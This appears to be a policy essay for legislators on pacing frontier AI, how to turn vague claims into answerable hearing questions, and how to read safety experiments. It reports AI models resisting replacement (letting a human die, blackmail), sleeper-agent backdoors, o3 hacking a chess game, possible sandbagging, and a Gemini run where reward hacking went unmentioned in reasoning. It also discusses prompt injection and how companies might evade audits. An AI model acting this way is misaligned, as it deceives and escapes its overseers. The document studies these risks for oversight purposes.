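The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026 is much less specific. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026), 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed it that day. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Fortune called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The signers didn't specify a quantity, baseline or duration, but they wanted only the means to slow down and left the decision for later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international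 coordination to pace automated research* points out that they didn't call for a stop or a pause.

### How much a waiting period delays

Amodei made the general claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still opposed a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

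The speed limit is a waiting period, whose details Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. A company with a new frontier model that has "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could increase it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow.

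| Proposal | What slows | Compared with what | Who must comply | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training of more powerful systems | GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | Not specified |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building and upgrading of AI data centres | Existing data centres | Anyone building in the US | Open-ended | A law that meets the conditions and expressly ends it |
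| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not specified | Not specified | Frontier developers, internationally | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model in capability research | Not specified | Frontier AI companies | Perhaps 60 to 90 days per model | The wait expires |

Amodei's proposal is the most specific of the four about recursive self-improvement, but two of its phrases are open to dispute. A company that improved its model in many small steps could argue that no single step was "significantly greater". It could also call research safety work even if the results would make the next model more capable.

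The missing baseline affects the arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the frontier stood still for the whole of a required wait, the rule would defer:

points deferred = 14 × (required wait − wait the company would have made anyway) / 365

with both waits in days, and zero in place of any negative answer. For a company that would otherwise have used its model at once, a 90-day wait defers about 3.5 points, a 60-day wait about 2.3 and Anthropic's 14-day wait about half a point. If the company would have spent 60 days on safety tests anyway, the 90-day rule defers only 1.2 points. If it would have waited 90 days, the rule defers nothing. A committee therefore can't judge the proposal without knowing how soon each company now puts a new model to work on research.

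Even 3.5 points would be hard to detect, because the 90 per cent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. An official couldn't tell from one model's score alone whether a 90-day wait had worked.

The formula is crude, because research doesn't stop during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the company carries on with its best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. But the wait applies to each new model, so the delays can add up. In their simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37.

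Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These results are broadly consistent with Gould and Bostock's. But both analyses used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the group that sent a witness to Hawley's hearing, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model is right.

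Lifland also estimated the effect of delaying a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while other research continued. Dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A 14-day delay at a different point, repeated for every model, would delay them by several weeks. So the length of the delay a rule requires can be a very poor guide to how much it delays dangerous capabilities.

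Critics could make these calculations because Amodei had given a number. In September he had argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock could show that, on their figures, his proposal would add about four months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei to be suggesting that we slow to about 50, but changed that figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

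### Four rules and how to get round them

About a week after the July letter, the AI Futures Project offered four options for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper is tentative, the product of less than a week's work, but it goes further than any of the proposals above in considering what an auditor would do.

**A full pause** would stop companies from improving frontier models, including those they use only internally. One way to enforce this is to make them use all their compute for inference (running finished models) for outside customers. An auditor would check that every chip was either serving customers or idle. Before the pause, a company could generate large amounts of training data to use once it ended. During the pause, its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The group sees the pause as a stopgap while regulators prepare something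 better.

**A split of compute** would reserve at least 70 per cent for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving up to 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check that the customers were genuine. Otherwise a company could pay an outside firm to use its models to generate training data and send the data back, or it could train new models on its customers' conversations.

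The safety share raises a harder problem, since much research makes models both safer and more capable. The group would have auditors check whether the company has published the work, with limited exceptions, rather than whether it concerns safety. A company that used this share for capability research would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. However, researchers may avoid testing their safety methods on the company's best models if they would have to publish the details, and the work could become less relevant. The group suggests starting with a safety share of around 5 per cent and raising it if the arrangement works.

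Regulators would adjust the shares as capabilities changed, so a company would gain by making its models underperform on tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and checking whether hidden ability appeared.

**Older models for research.** Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Going by release dates on Epoch's index, researchers in early June 2026 would have been limited to GPT-5, which scored 150, when the newest model scored 162.5. An auditor would look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. A company might disguise research as testing or monitoring if the rule exempted those activities. It might also use a rival's newer model for the research.

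This option has an unusual political advantage. People who doubt that AI is about to speed up AI research dramatically can accept the rule without expecting to lose much, because it delays progress much less if they are right.

Under a **cap on risk**, a company would have to keep the existential risk from its operations below about 1 per cent a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates.

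The 1 per cent comes from an example. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could reduce this chance to around 40 per cent, spread over three companies. Three companies that each ran an independent risk of 1 per cent a month for 18 months would have a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent, which is close to the group's figure. But a slowdown would make the period longer than 18 months, so the monthly cap would have to be lower to keep the same total. The group calls the threshold "enormously high". For comparison, the US aviation regulator's limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour.

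The risk cap is the closest of the four to what people want, and the group called a well-run version ideal. It also has the least operational meaning. If one assessor puts the monthly risk at 0.5 per cent and another at 3 per cent, a month without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of who is right. A company could press assessors for a low estimate, or a hostile government could press for a high one, and in either case it would be hard to prove that the assessor's judgment was biased. By contrast, a company that secretly moved chips from customers to research would be breaking a rule that an auditor could check in its records.

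The group has since increasingly favored measures that auditors can check. By December, Lifland was recommending limits on research compute and referring readers to a post titled *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*.

All four options would at first bind only American companies, which limits how long they could last. The group estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American development stopped completely. A rule that binds one country can gain about a year on this estimate, while an international agreement could gain much more time.

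### Measures that disagree

A legislator who wants to slow AI also has to know how fast it is advancing. Epoch AI's index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with an earlier trend of 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. Epoch AI also found strong evidence in three of the four measures it compared that progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models.

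Pretraining loss, a different measure, changed much more abruptly in 2026. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text that actually comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations.

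*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The data cover 13 models from one company, tested on its own code. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. If so, part of the jump is catching up, and the new rate is a poor basis for long-range forecasts.

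Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A senator who asked three truthful witnesses how much AI progress had sped up could hear "seven times", "twice" and "not significantly".

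The answers differ partly because the companies differ, but the measures also record different things. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding successful answers, accounted for much of the difference. Epoch's own table shows a slightly smaller gap of about 18 points, but that is still more than a year of progress at the usual rate, and a limit on pretraining loss would not have prevented any of it.

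In 2026 the reverse happened. Loss fell quickly while index scores stayed near their trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how well they use additional output.

These disagreements matter in practice because Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard. This is one of the few proposals with a real end condition, although nobody has yet set the limit or the standard. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Companies would have a reason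 to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could spend the delay finding better training methods.

A determined company could also defeat the measure itself. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would be high enough to stay within the limit however capable it was.

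The choice of measure also changes how much progress a delay appears to defer. If the index rose 28 points a year, twice Epoch's trend, a 90-day wait would defer about 7 points instead of 3.5. The same rule would look twice as effective, but companies would also be advancing twice as fast between waits.

### Building the tools first

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* had a reasonable case for not choosing a metric, since there is so little agreement on one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads their letter as a request to prepare mechanisms, not to change the pace now. Preparation takes time, and a government that waited for everyone to agree on a metric might have no way to enforce a limit when it needed one.

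This reply is stronger because many limits depend on the same records. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing rule requires an audited account of how companies use their compute. To enforce a waiting period, for example, an auditor has to confirm that no machine in the company is using the new model for research, that copies outside the company aren't doing the research instead, and that the company has no hidden compute. A rule that required approval before large training runs would need much of the same information. Regulators can therefore start collecting it before they decide which quantity to limit.

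*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how this could work. A company would log each computing job with its user, chip type and hours, classify it by whether it helped make models more capable, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, 64 per cent of compute goes to capability research and 19 per cent to serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability work from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that could follow once AI automates AI research, by about a year.

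They admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic method of logging. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company that reported 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent.

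A call to build tools first can be as vague as a call to "slow down". Leicht warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms now, policymakers will turn to flawed ones later. A legislator who supports the July letter could begin by asking each company what share of its compute went to capability research in the last quarter, and who checked the figure.

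## Turning a general claim into a question someone can answer

A legislator who asks what share of a company's compute went to capability research last quarter has replaced a general claim with something the company could look up. The question could still fail. People disagree about what counts as capability research, the witness may never have seen the figure, and the legislator may not know what to do with the answer. Eight steps, taken in order, deal with most of these problems:

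1. Name the system and its version. A company may change the model behind a product without changing the product's name.
2. Name the setting, including the tools the system has and what it may do with them.
3. Name the behaviour as something an observer could see. "Deleted a file it had orders to keep" will do, but "went rogue" won't.
4. Set a threshold or a comparison, such as one message in a thousand, or the error rate of the staff who used to do the job.
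5. Fix the period, with dates.
6. Name the record that would hold the answer.
7. Name the person who can give it.
8. Decide beforehand what each possible answer would change. Members of a House committee usually get five minutes each, and a question wastes some of them if every answer would lead to the same vote.

Naming the behaviour and the right person matters most when the answer may lead to a law. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that a measure is likely to work better the more precisely lawmakers identify the harm and whoever is best placed to prevent it. The primer supports this with examples rather than measurements, but one is persuasive. The press describes both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, but Colorado's law deals with biased decisions by automated systems and California's with catastrophic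 risks from frontier models. Somebody who wanted to know whether "AI legislation" was working would need quite different records for each law.

A server log that an AI agent can't edit is much better evidence of what the agent did than the agent's own summary of its working day. Such records are easy to overlook, partly because it is tempting to ask the AI system itself. Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned a House subcommittee in March 2023 against asking an AI to explain its reasoning and assuming that its answers are credible, according to MIT News' *MIT professor to Congress*. Sometimes only the company under inquiry has the record. The Institute for Law & AI points this out about psychological harm, where the platforms under suspicion often control all the data on how long people use them. A committee can then ask for the log itself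 instead of a figure that the company has taken from it.

Even an exact question fails if it is put to the wrong person. At a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025, published as *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Representative Ritchie Torres asked Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, what percentage of new American generating capacity came from clean energy. Clark didn't know, so Torres supplied his own figure of 90 per cent, which nobody present could confirm or dispute. A question about an AI system may need to go to several people. Mądry described a supply chain in which one company trains a general model and others build specialised tools on it, which makes it hard to know who is responsible when something fails.

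### Two checks on the wording

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, used an imaginary clairvoyant to test whether a question was clear. She knows every fact about the past and the future, but she won't guess what anybody means. The question is clear if she could answer it without having to ask anything first.

"Is this hiring software fair?" fails the clairvoyant test. The Institute for Law & AI reports that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which exclude one another. Even a clairvoyant who knew every applicant and every decision would have to ask which definition to use. Forecasts often fail the test too. Clark told the June 2025 hearing that it could be possible to build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. Late 2026 has arrived, but we can't tell from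 that comparison alone whether he was right.

The test also catches ambiguity in questions that look precise. If a senator asked how many messages an agent deleted last month, the clairvoyant would need to ask whether moving a message to the trash counts. But a question can pass the test and still be impossible for any witness to answer, such as how many messages the agent will delete next year. An answerable question also needs a record that contains the answer and a person who can report it.

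The other check comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a set of triplets:

risk = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ is how likely it is and xᵢ is its consequence. So asking "what is the risk?" means asking what can happen, how likely it is and what would follow. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies the same definition to AI.

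The claim that "AI is out of control" describes at most a scenario, and a reassuring witness may offer even less. Paté-Cornell explains in a paper for the Hoover Institution that a risk assessment without numbers generally produces adjectives such as "small". A small risk could be an unlikely catastrophe or a frequent nuisance, so a legislator who hears the word should ask which one the witness means.

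### An agent in a federal inbox

Suppose a federal disaster-relief agency lets an AI agent manage the inbox of one of its claims offices. A constituent tells a senator that the agent is out of control, and the senator wants to know what to ask.

Stix and colleagues, whose degrees of loss of control separate minor deviations from disasters, also offer a practical way to generate questions. They argue that researchers don't yet agree on which capabilities could cause a loss of control, or at what level, but that officials can already examine three things outside the model:

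- The **deployment context** is what the system is for and where it works. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a very different context from one that helps the same army choose targets.
- **Affordances** are the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an email account or an internet connection.
- **Permissions** are what the system has authority to do with them.

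To post on a social media site, an agent must be able to reach the site and have permission to post. An agent that can reach the site but lacks permission can still read it.

Stix and colleagues treat an inbox as higher-stakes if a leak could endanger somebody's life or well-being. An inbox full of newsletters isn't, but one that contains disaster victims' addresses, medical details and bank accounts probably is. They also recommend looking for failures that could spread to other systems. The senator should therefore ask which other systems act on the agent's messages. If the payments system releases money whenever it receives an approval from the claims office, an approval the agent emails by mistake will release money too.

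For affordances and permissions, the researchers work through an assistant that manages one person's email. They would take away its internet access and its power to delete messages, because it can do the job without either. Archiving, for example, tidies an inbox just as well and nobody loses anything. They would then narrow what remains. Most of their suggestions convert easily into questions for the agency:

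| What the agent can do | What could go wrong | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inbox | It quotes one claimant's medical details to another | Can it read anything beyond the conversation it is answering? |
| Send replies | It tells a claimant the wrong deadline | Which kinds of reply can it send without an employee's approval? |
| Delete messages | An appeal disappears | Which of its tasks would be impossible if it could only archive messages? |
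| Open files | It attaches a confidential document | Which folders can it open? |
| Download attachments | It installs malicious software | Which file types can it download? |
| Ask staff for more access | Staff agree without thinking about the consequences | How many such requests did staff grant last quarter? |

The example deliberately leaves out attacks, which is a serious omission for a public agency. Anybody can email a claims office, so an attacker could hide instructions to the agent in an ordinary-looking message, a technique called prompt injection. The senator should also ask how many of the hidden instructions in the agency's most recent test the agent obeyed.

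These questions describe what the agent could do. To find out what it did, the senator goes through the eight steps. Say the agent is version 3.2 and that the agency assured the committee in the spring that an employee approved every outgoing message. This assurance supplies the threshold, which is zero. The mail server has the record, and the agency's chief information officer can obtain it. The finished question is:

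*According to the mail server's log, how many messages did version 3.2 of the claims office's agent send outside the agency between 1 July and 30 September 2026 without an employee's approval?*

Before asking, the senator decides what to do about each answer.

| Answer | What the senator does |
|---|---|
| None | Accepts the assurance, and asks again when the agency changes the model or the agent's access |
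| One or more | Asks for the messages, and asks the agency to suspend the agent's permission to send until it knows what happened |
| The log doesn't show who approved what | Asks the agency to record approvals before the agent sends anything else |

Committees could easily forget to plan for the last answer, but it may be the most useful because it shows that the agency had no way of knowing whether its assurance was true.

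The question's wording matters. Suppose the senator had asked how many messages the agent sent without the approval *its settings required*. If an administrator had switched off the approval setting in June, the official could truthfully have answered "none", even though the agent had sent every message without anyone's approval.

A log covers only what has already happened, while the triplets can also cover what might happen. Suppose the office holds records on 200,000 people. In one scenario, the agent sends a letter to the wrong address 500 times a year, exposing one person's details each time. In another, there is a 1 in 400 chance each year that it obeys a hidden instruction and forwards all the records to a thief. Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives an average of 500 people exposed a year in both cases. But the first calls for an address check, and the second for a limit on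 how many records the agent can send. The second would also probably be missing from last quarter's log, so a senator who asked only for a count of incidents would not hear about it.

Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition to account for scenarios that a list may leave out. The senator can do the same by asking the official what the agent could do with its present access that isn't on the agency's list.

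### The two claims rewritten

The same method works for the general claims. In the questions below, M stands for a named model and version, and the dates are examples. "AI is out of control" could become:

| Question | Who could answer |
|---|---|
| Between 1 July and 30 September 2026, how many times did an agent running M inside your company keep working for more than a minute after an employee ordered it to stop? | The company |
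| In the same period, how many times did such an agent use a password or access key that nobody had given it for its task? | The company |
| How many minutes did your most recent drill take to halt every copy of M on computers you control? | The company, or an outside evaluator who watched the drill |
| On 1 December 2026, which of your AI agents could send messages, delete records or make payments without an employee's approval? | A federal agency |
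| In how many of 1,000 trials did M switch off monitoring software that its instructions told it to leave on? | An outside evaluator |
| Between 1 January and 30 September 2026, how many incidents did AI companies report to California as losses of control under SB 53? | A state agency |

"AI needs to be slowed down" could become:

| Question | Who could answer |
|---|---|
| Between 1 July and 30 September 2026, what percentage of your chip-hours went to capability research, as the committee's attached definition describes it? | The company, with an auditor to check |
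| How many days after M finished training did your staff first use it to develop a later model? | The company |
| Which of the safety tests you had planned for M were unfinished on the day you released it? | The company |
| For how many days before its release did you have access to M? | An outside evaluator |
| By how many points did the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise between 1 December 2025 and 1 December 2026? | Epoch AI, an outside evaluator |
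| On 1 December 2026, how many of your employees worked full time on testing frontier models? | A federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

Half of the twelve questions depend on a company's own records. This is unavoidable when a question is about what happens inside the company, but an outside evaluator can sometimes check the answer.

The answers can test one reason for slowing AI down, though they can't prove that it needs to be slowed. If companies released their models before finishing safety tests, a mandatory wait would give them time to finish. If they had finished the tests weeks before release, supporters of a wait would need a different reason, such as giving everyone else time to prepare.

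Most of the questions are about the past, while many warnings, including Sanders's, are about the future. To examine a prediction, a committee could ask several forecasters how likely it is that, before 1 January 2028, an AI system will cause more than $1.4 billion of damage after its operators have ordered it to stop. Their answers would be judgments and might differ enormously, but they would all be about the same event, and in 2028 the committee could see whose forecasts had been better.

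### What members of Congress asked

The official topic of the 25 June 2025 hearing was competition with China. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* during his opening statement and described it as the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army". Some of the later questions were much better than this opening suggested, and the transcript shows how much a member's phrasing of a question matters.

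Krishnamoorthi asked about an Anthropic experiment in which an AI called Alex learned that a man called Kyle wanted to replace it. He said that Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, chose to save itself and "essentially, kill the human", and asked Clark to confirm this. Clark replied that Anthropic puts its models into extreme scenarios and that "sometimes they take actions" which the company then has to study. "So the answer is yes," said Krishnamoorthi, and Clark agreed. The most informative word in Clark's reply was "sometimes", which a yes-or-no answer leaves out. Krishnamoorthi could have asked in how many trials Alex let Kyle die.

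Representative Neal Dunn of Florida asked about the same kind of worry in both a bad way and a good way. He described a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer, and asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" Clark told him not to worry, because AI companies do this safety research and publish it. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with the conclusion but pointed out that Clark hadn't explained it. Publishing a test that found blackmail doesn't make a model less likely to blackmail anyone. Clark's answer was a version of "we take safety seriously", and asking a witness whether to worry tends to draw that kind of answer.

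Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave one way for six months and then another. Clark said Anthropic's research had shown how somebody could build a "sleeper agent" into a model and set it off with a particular word or phrase. He estimated that one of the company's teams would need a month to test a model for this. Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better, but he now had a figure he could use. At that rate, an agency would need one such team for a year to check a dozen models.

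Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii raised superintelligence when her time was nearly gone. She asked whether authoritarian states could lose control of their own AI systems, whether this could have global consequences, and whether any country's loss of control could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to contend with. None of the witnesses had time to reply, so she requested written answers. Compound questions like this are risky even in writing, because a witness can answer the easiest part at length and hardly mention the others. Tokuda could have numbered the parts and asked for a separate answer to each.

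Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas came closest to the central issue. He said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to conduct their own research and development, and asked how the United States could best harness this while keeping Chinese systems from developing the same capabilities. Clark said that intelligence agencies urgently needed to find out whether Chinese systems could do AI research. He added that nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. Moran had identified a specific mechanism, which most members did not, but his question only called for advice. He might have learned more by asking Clark which steps in training Anthropic's newest model were carried out by an AI system without an employee checking the result.

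Moran also wanted "a definite understanding" of the red line that China must not cross, which was a good request for a threshold. Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, placed the line at an "AGI-level system that could take control of its own destiny" and build its successors. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches human abilities.) Beall called this line very clear, but the clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as AGI-level and how a system takes control of its destiny. Moran's time was nearly up, and he agreed without asking what people would observe if a system crossed the line.

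Representative Ro Khanna of California asked the most useful follow-ups. He began with whether high-risk uses of AI should face mandatory third-party checks. Clark thought it was too early, because people first had to agree on the tests. Khanna asked who would design them, and Clark listed the companies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and other parts of the government. Khanna then asked by when, and Clark said ideally "within a year". That answer gave an approximate date after which it would no longer be too early, so since 25 June 2026 any member of the committee could have asked whether the tests existed.

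A question can also be worded so that it has only one reasonable answer. Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, whether prioritising safety "to too great a degree" could inhibit America's speed. Mahnken said, "Absolutely. Absolutely." As Mowshowitz observed, the claim was obviously true as Johnson phrased it, because "too great" already means excessive. Johnson could have asked which safety test had delayed the release of an American model, and by how many days.

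Questions about intentions have a similar weakness. Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa asked how Anthropic managed potential conflicts of interest, given that some of its staff had held influential roles elsewhere. Clark replied that the company had a "simple goal" of winning the race and making reliable technology. No record could disprove this. Hinson could have asked which employees had withdrawn from which decisions because of a conflict. Intentions matter, especially where a law punishes recklessness, but a committee can learn more about them from what people knew and did than from what they say they want.

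*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) is a transcript of another hearing, held a year later on 4 June 2026. The chair, Andy Ogles of Tennessee, asked how to regulate AI to protect the public without falling behind China. Sandra Joyce of Google called this "the work of our generation" and said that regulation should be bold and responsible.

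Delia Ramirez of Illinois instead described a case in which an autonomous AI system runs the cybersecurity for a city's water supply, mistakes a clean system for a compromised one, and shuts off access to it. The water service then fails. "Who is responsible under current law?" she asked. Matthew Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said he didn't know. She asked what recourse the residents would have, and he wasn't sure.

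Guariglia's "I don't know" was a better answer than Joyce's, because the subcommittee learned from it what to find out next. But it didn't prove that the law has a gap. Guariglia works on surveillance and civil liberties, and a liability specialist might have known the answer. Ramirez could have sent the same question to the city's lawyers and asked to see the contract with the company that supplied the system.

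A question can also be so narrow that a true answer misleads. At the same hearing Jack Cable, who runs a software security company, said that AI coding agents write more secure code per line than people do. A member who asked only about flaws per line would have been reassured. But he also said that GitHub, a website where programmers store code, was reporting 14 times as much new code in 2026 as in 2025. Even if the 2026 code had half as many flaws per line, it would have seven times as many flaws in total as the 2025 code.

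A member can guard against this by asking for the total as well as the rate and asking what the figure leaves out. Cable volunteered the volume, but a witness with something to hide wouldn't, and a narrow question would let that witness omit it without lying.

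## Asking what an experiment showed

When Krishnamoorthi asked Clark about the AI that let a man die to avoid replacement, he was asking about a single experiment. Many claims that reach a committee rest on one test, including some of the most reassuring. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the game in 88 per cent of its runs. On the reassuring side, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are "far less likely to cheat" on complex tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

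"Far less likely" is a comparison without its numbers. A model that cheats on one task in 20 is far less likely to cheat than a predecessor that cheated on half of them, but a hospital might not want either. Before a committee relies on a result like this, it should ask at least six questions. For the chess test, the answers are mostly easy to find:

| Question | Chess test |
|---|---|
| Which model? | o3, and the earlier o1-preview |
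| How many runs? | 123 for o1-preview |
| How often did the behaviour occur? | o3 hacked in 88% of runs; o1-preview tried to in 36% |
| Did the researchers build the test to provoke it? | They told the models to win a game that no model could win fairly |
| Compared with what? | The two models with each other |
| Does the setting resemble real use? | Few customers need to beat Stockfish, but many coding agents can edit files that affect how people judge their work |

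The number of runs determines how precise the rate is. With 123 runs, a measured rate of 36 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 28 to 45 per cent. One figure describes hacking and the other describes attempts, so a member who wants to compare them should check that Palisade counted the same thing for both models. Ward adds that the August 2025 version of Palisade's paper superseded the figures that had circulated in the press, so a member who quotes an old news story may be quoting an outdated number.

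The most useful missing comparison would be with a game the model could win honestly. If o3 hacked that game too, its cheating would have little to do with desperation.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Researchers distinguish between a model's capabilities, or what it can do, and its propensities, or what it tends to do in given circumstances. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in your street, but you can't infer from that whether she burgles houses.

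Capability and propensity need different tests. One success in a thousand attempts is enough to show that a model can break into a secure server, so evaluators looking for a capability should push the model as hard as they can. A propensity is how often a model does something, which depends on the circumstances, so a rate measured by pushing hard applies only to models under the same pressure.

Dangerous capabilities and dangerous tendencies may need different laws. If a model can help to design a pathogen, a legislature may want to control who uses it, even if it behaves well in other uses. But restricting access to honest users won't solve the problem if a model tends to switch off monitoring software.

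Companies already report what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) has one section on "concerning propensities" and another on capabilities that people could use for good or harm. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses capability thresholds and alignment in separate chapters. A member can therefore ask which kind of result a witness is quoting, and expect the witness to know. A model's name also isn't always enough to identify the version tested. xAI ran its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy saved shortly before release, so a careful member would ask what changed afterwards.

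Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one. When a model fails a test, the testers may have used the wrong prompts or given it poor tools, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is unusually open about this problem. Anthropic argued that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks and, separately, that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals. But it admitted that it lacked "high confidence" in its elicitation, meaning its attempts to draw out the model's full abilities.

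The second argument is meant to help if the first one fails, because a model that is good at deception may still be safe if it has no dangerous goals. But the arguments aren't fully independent, since a model that is better at deception than the tests showed could also be better at hiding its goals from the people looking for them.

A negative answer about capability can also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities a model needs for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. This is compatible with Owen's "No", since a model can be improving rapidly at a job it can't yet do. A committee that heard only one of these witnesses would get a very incomplete picture.

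### Fewer words about cheating

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. Under this penalty, the model could improve its score either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

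If a senator had asked only how much less the model discussed shortcuts by the end, a Google witness could truthfully have answered 61 per cent. The senator would probably have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* quotes a passage from Google's safety report showing that the 61 per cent refers to how often hacking-related *words* appeared (Cheng, 2026). Over the same period, however, signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

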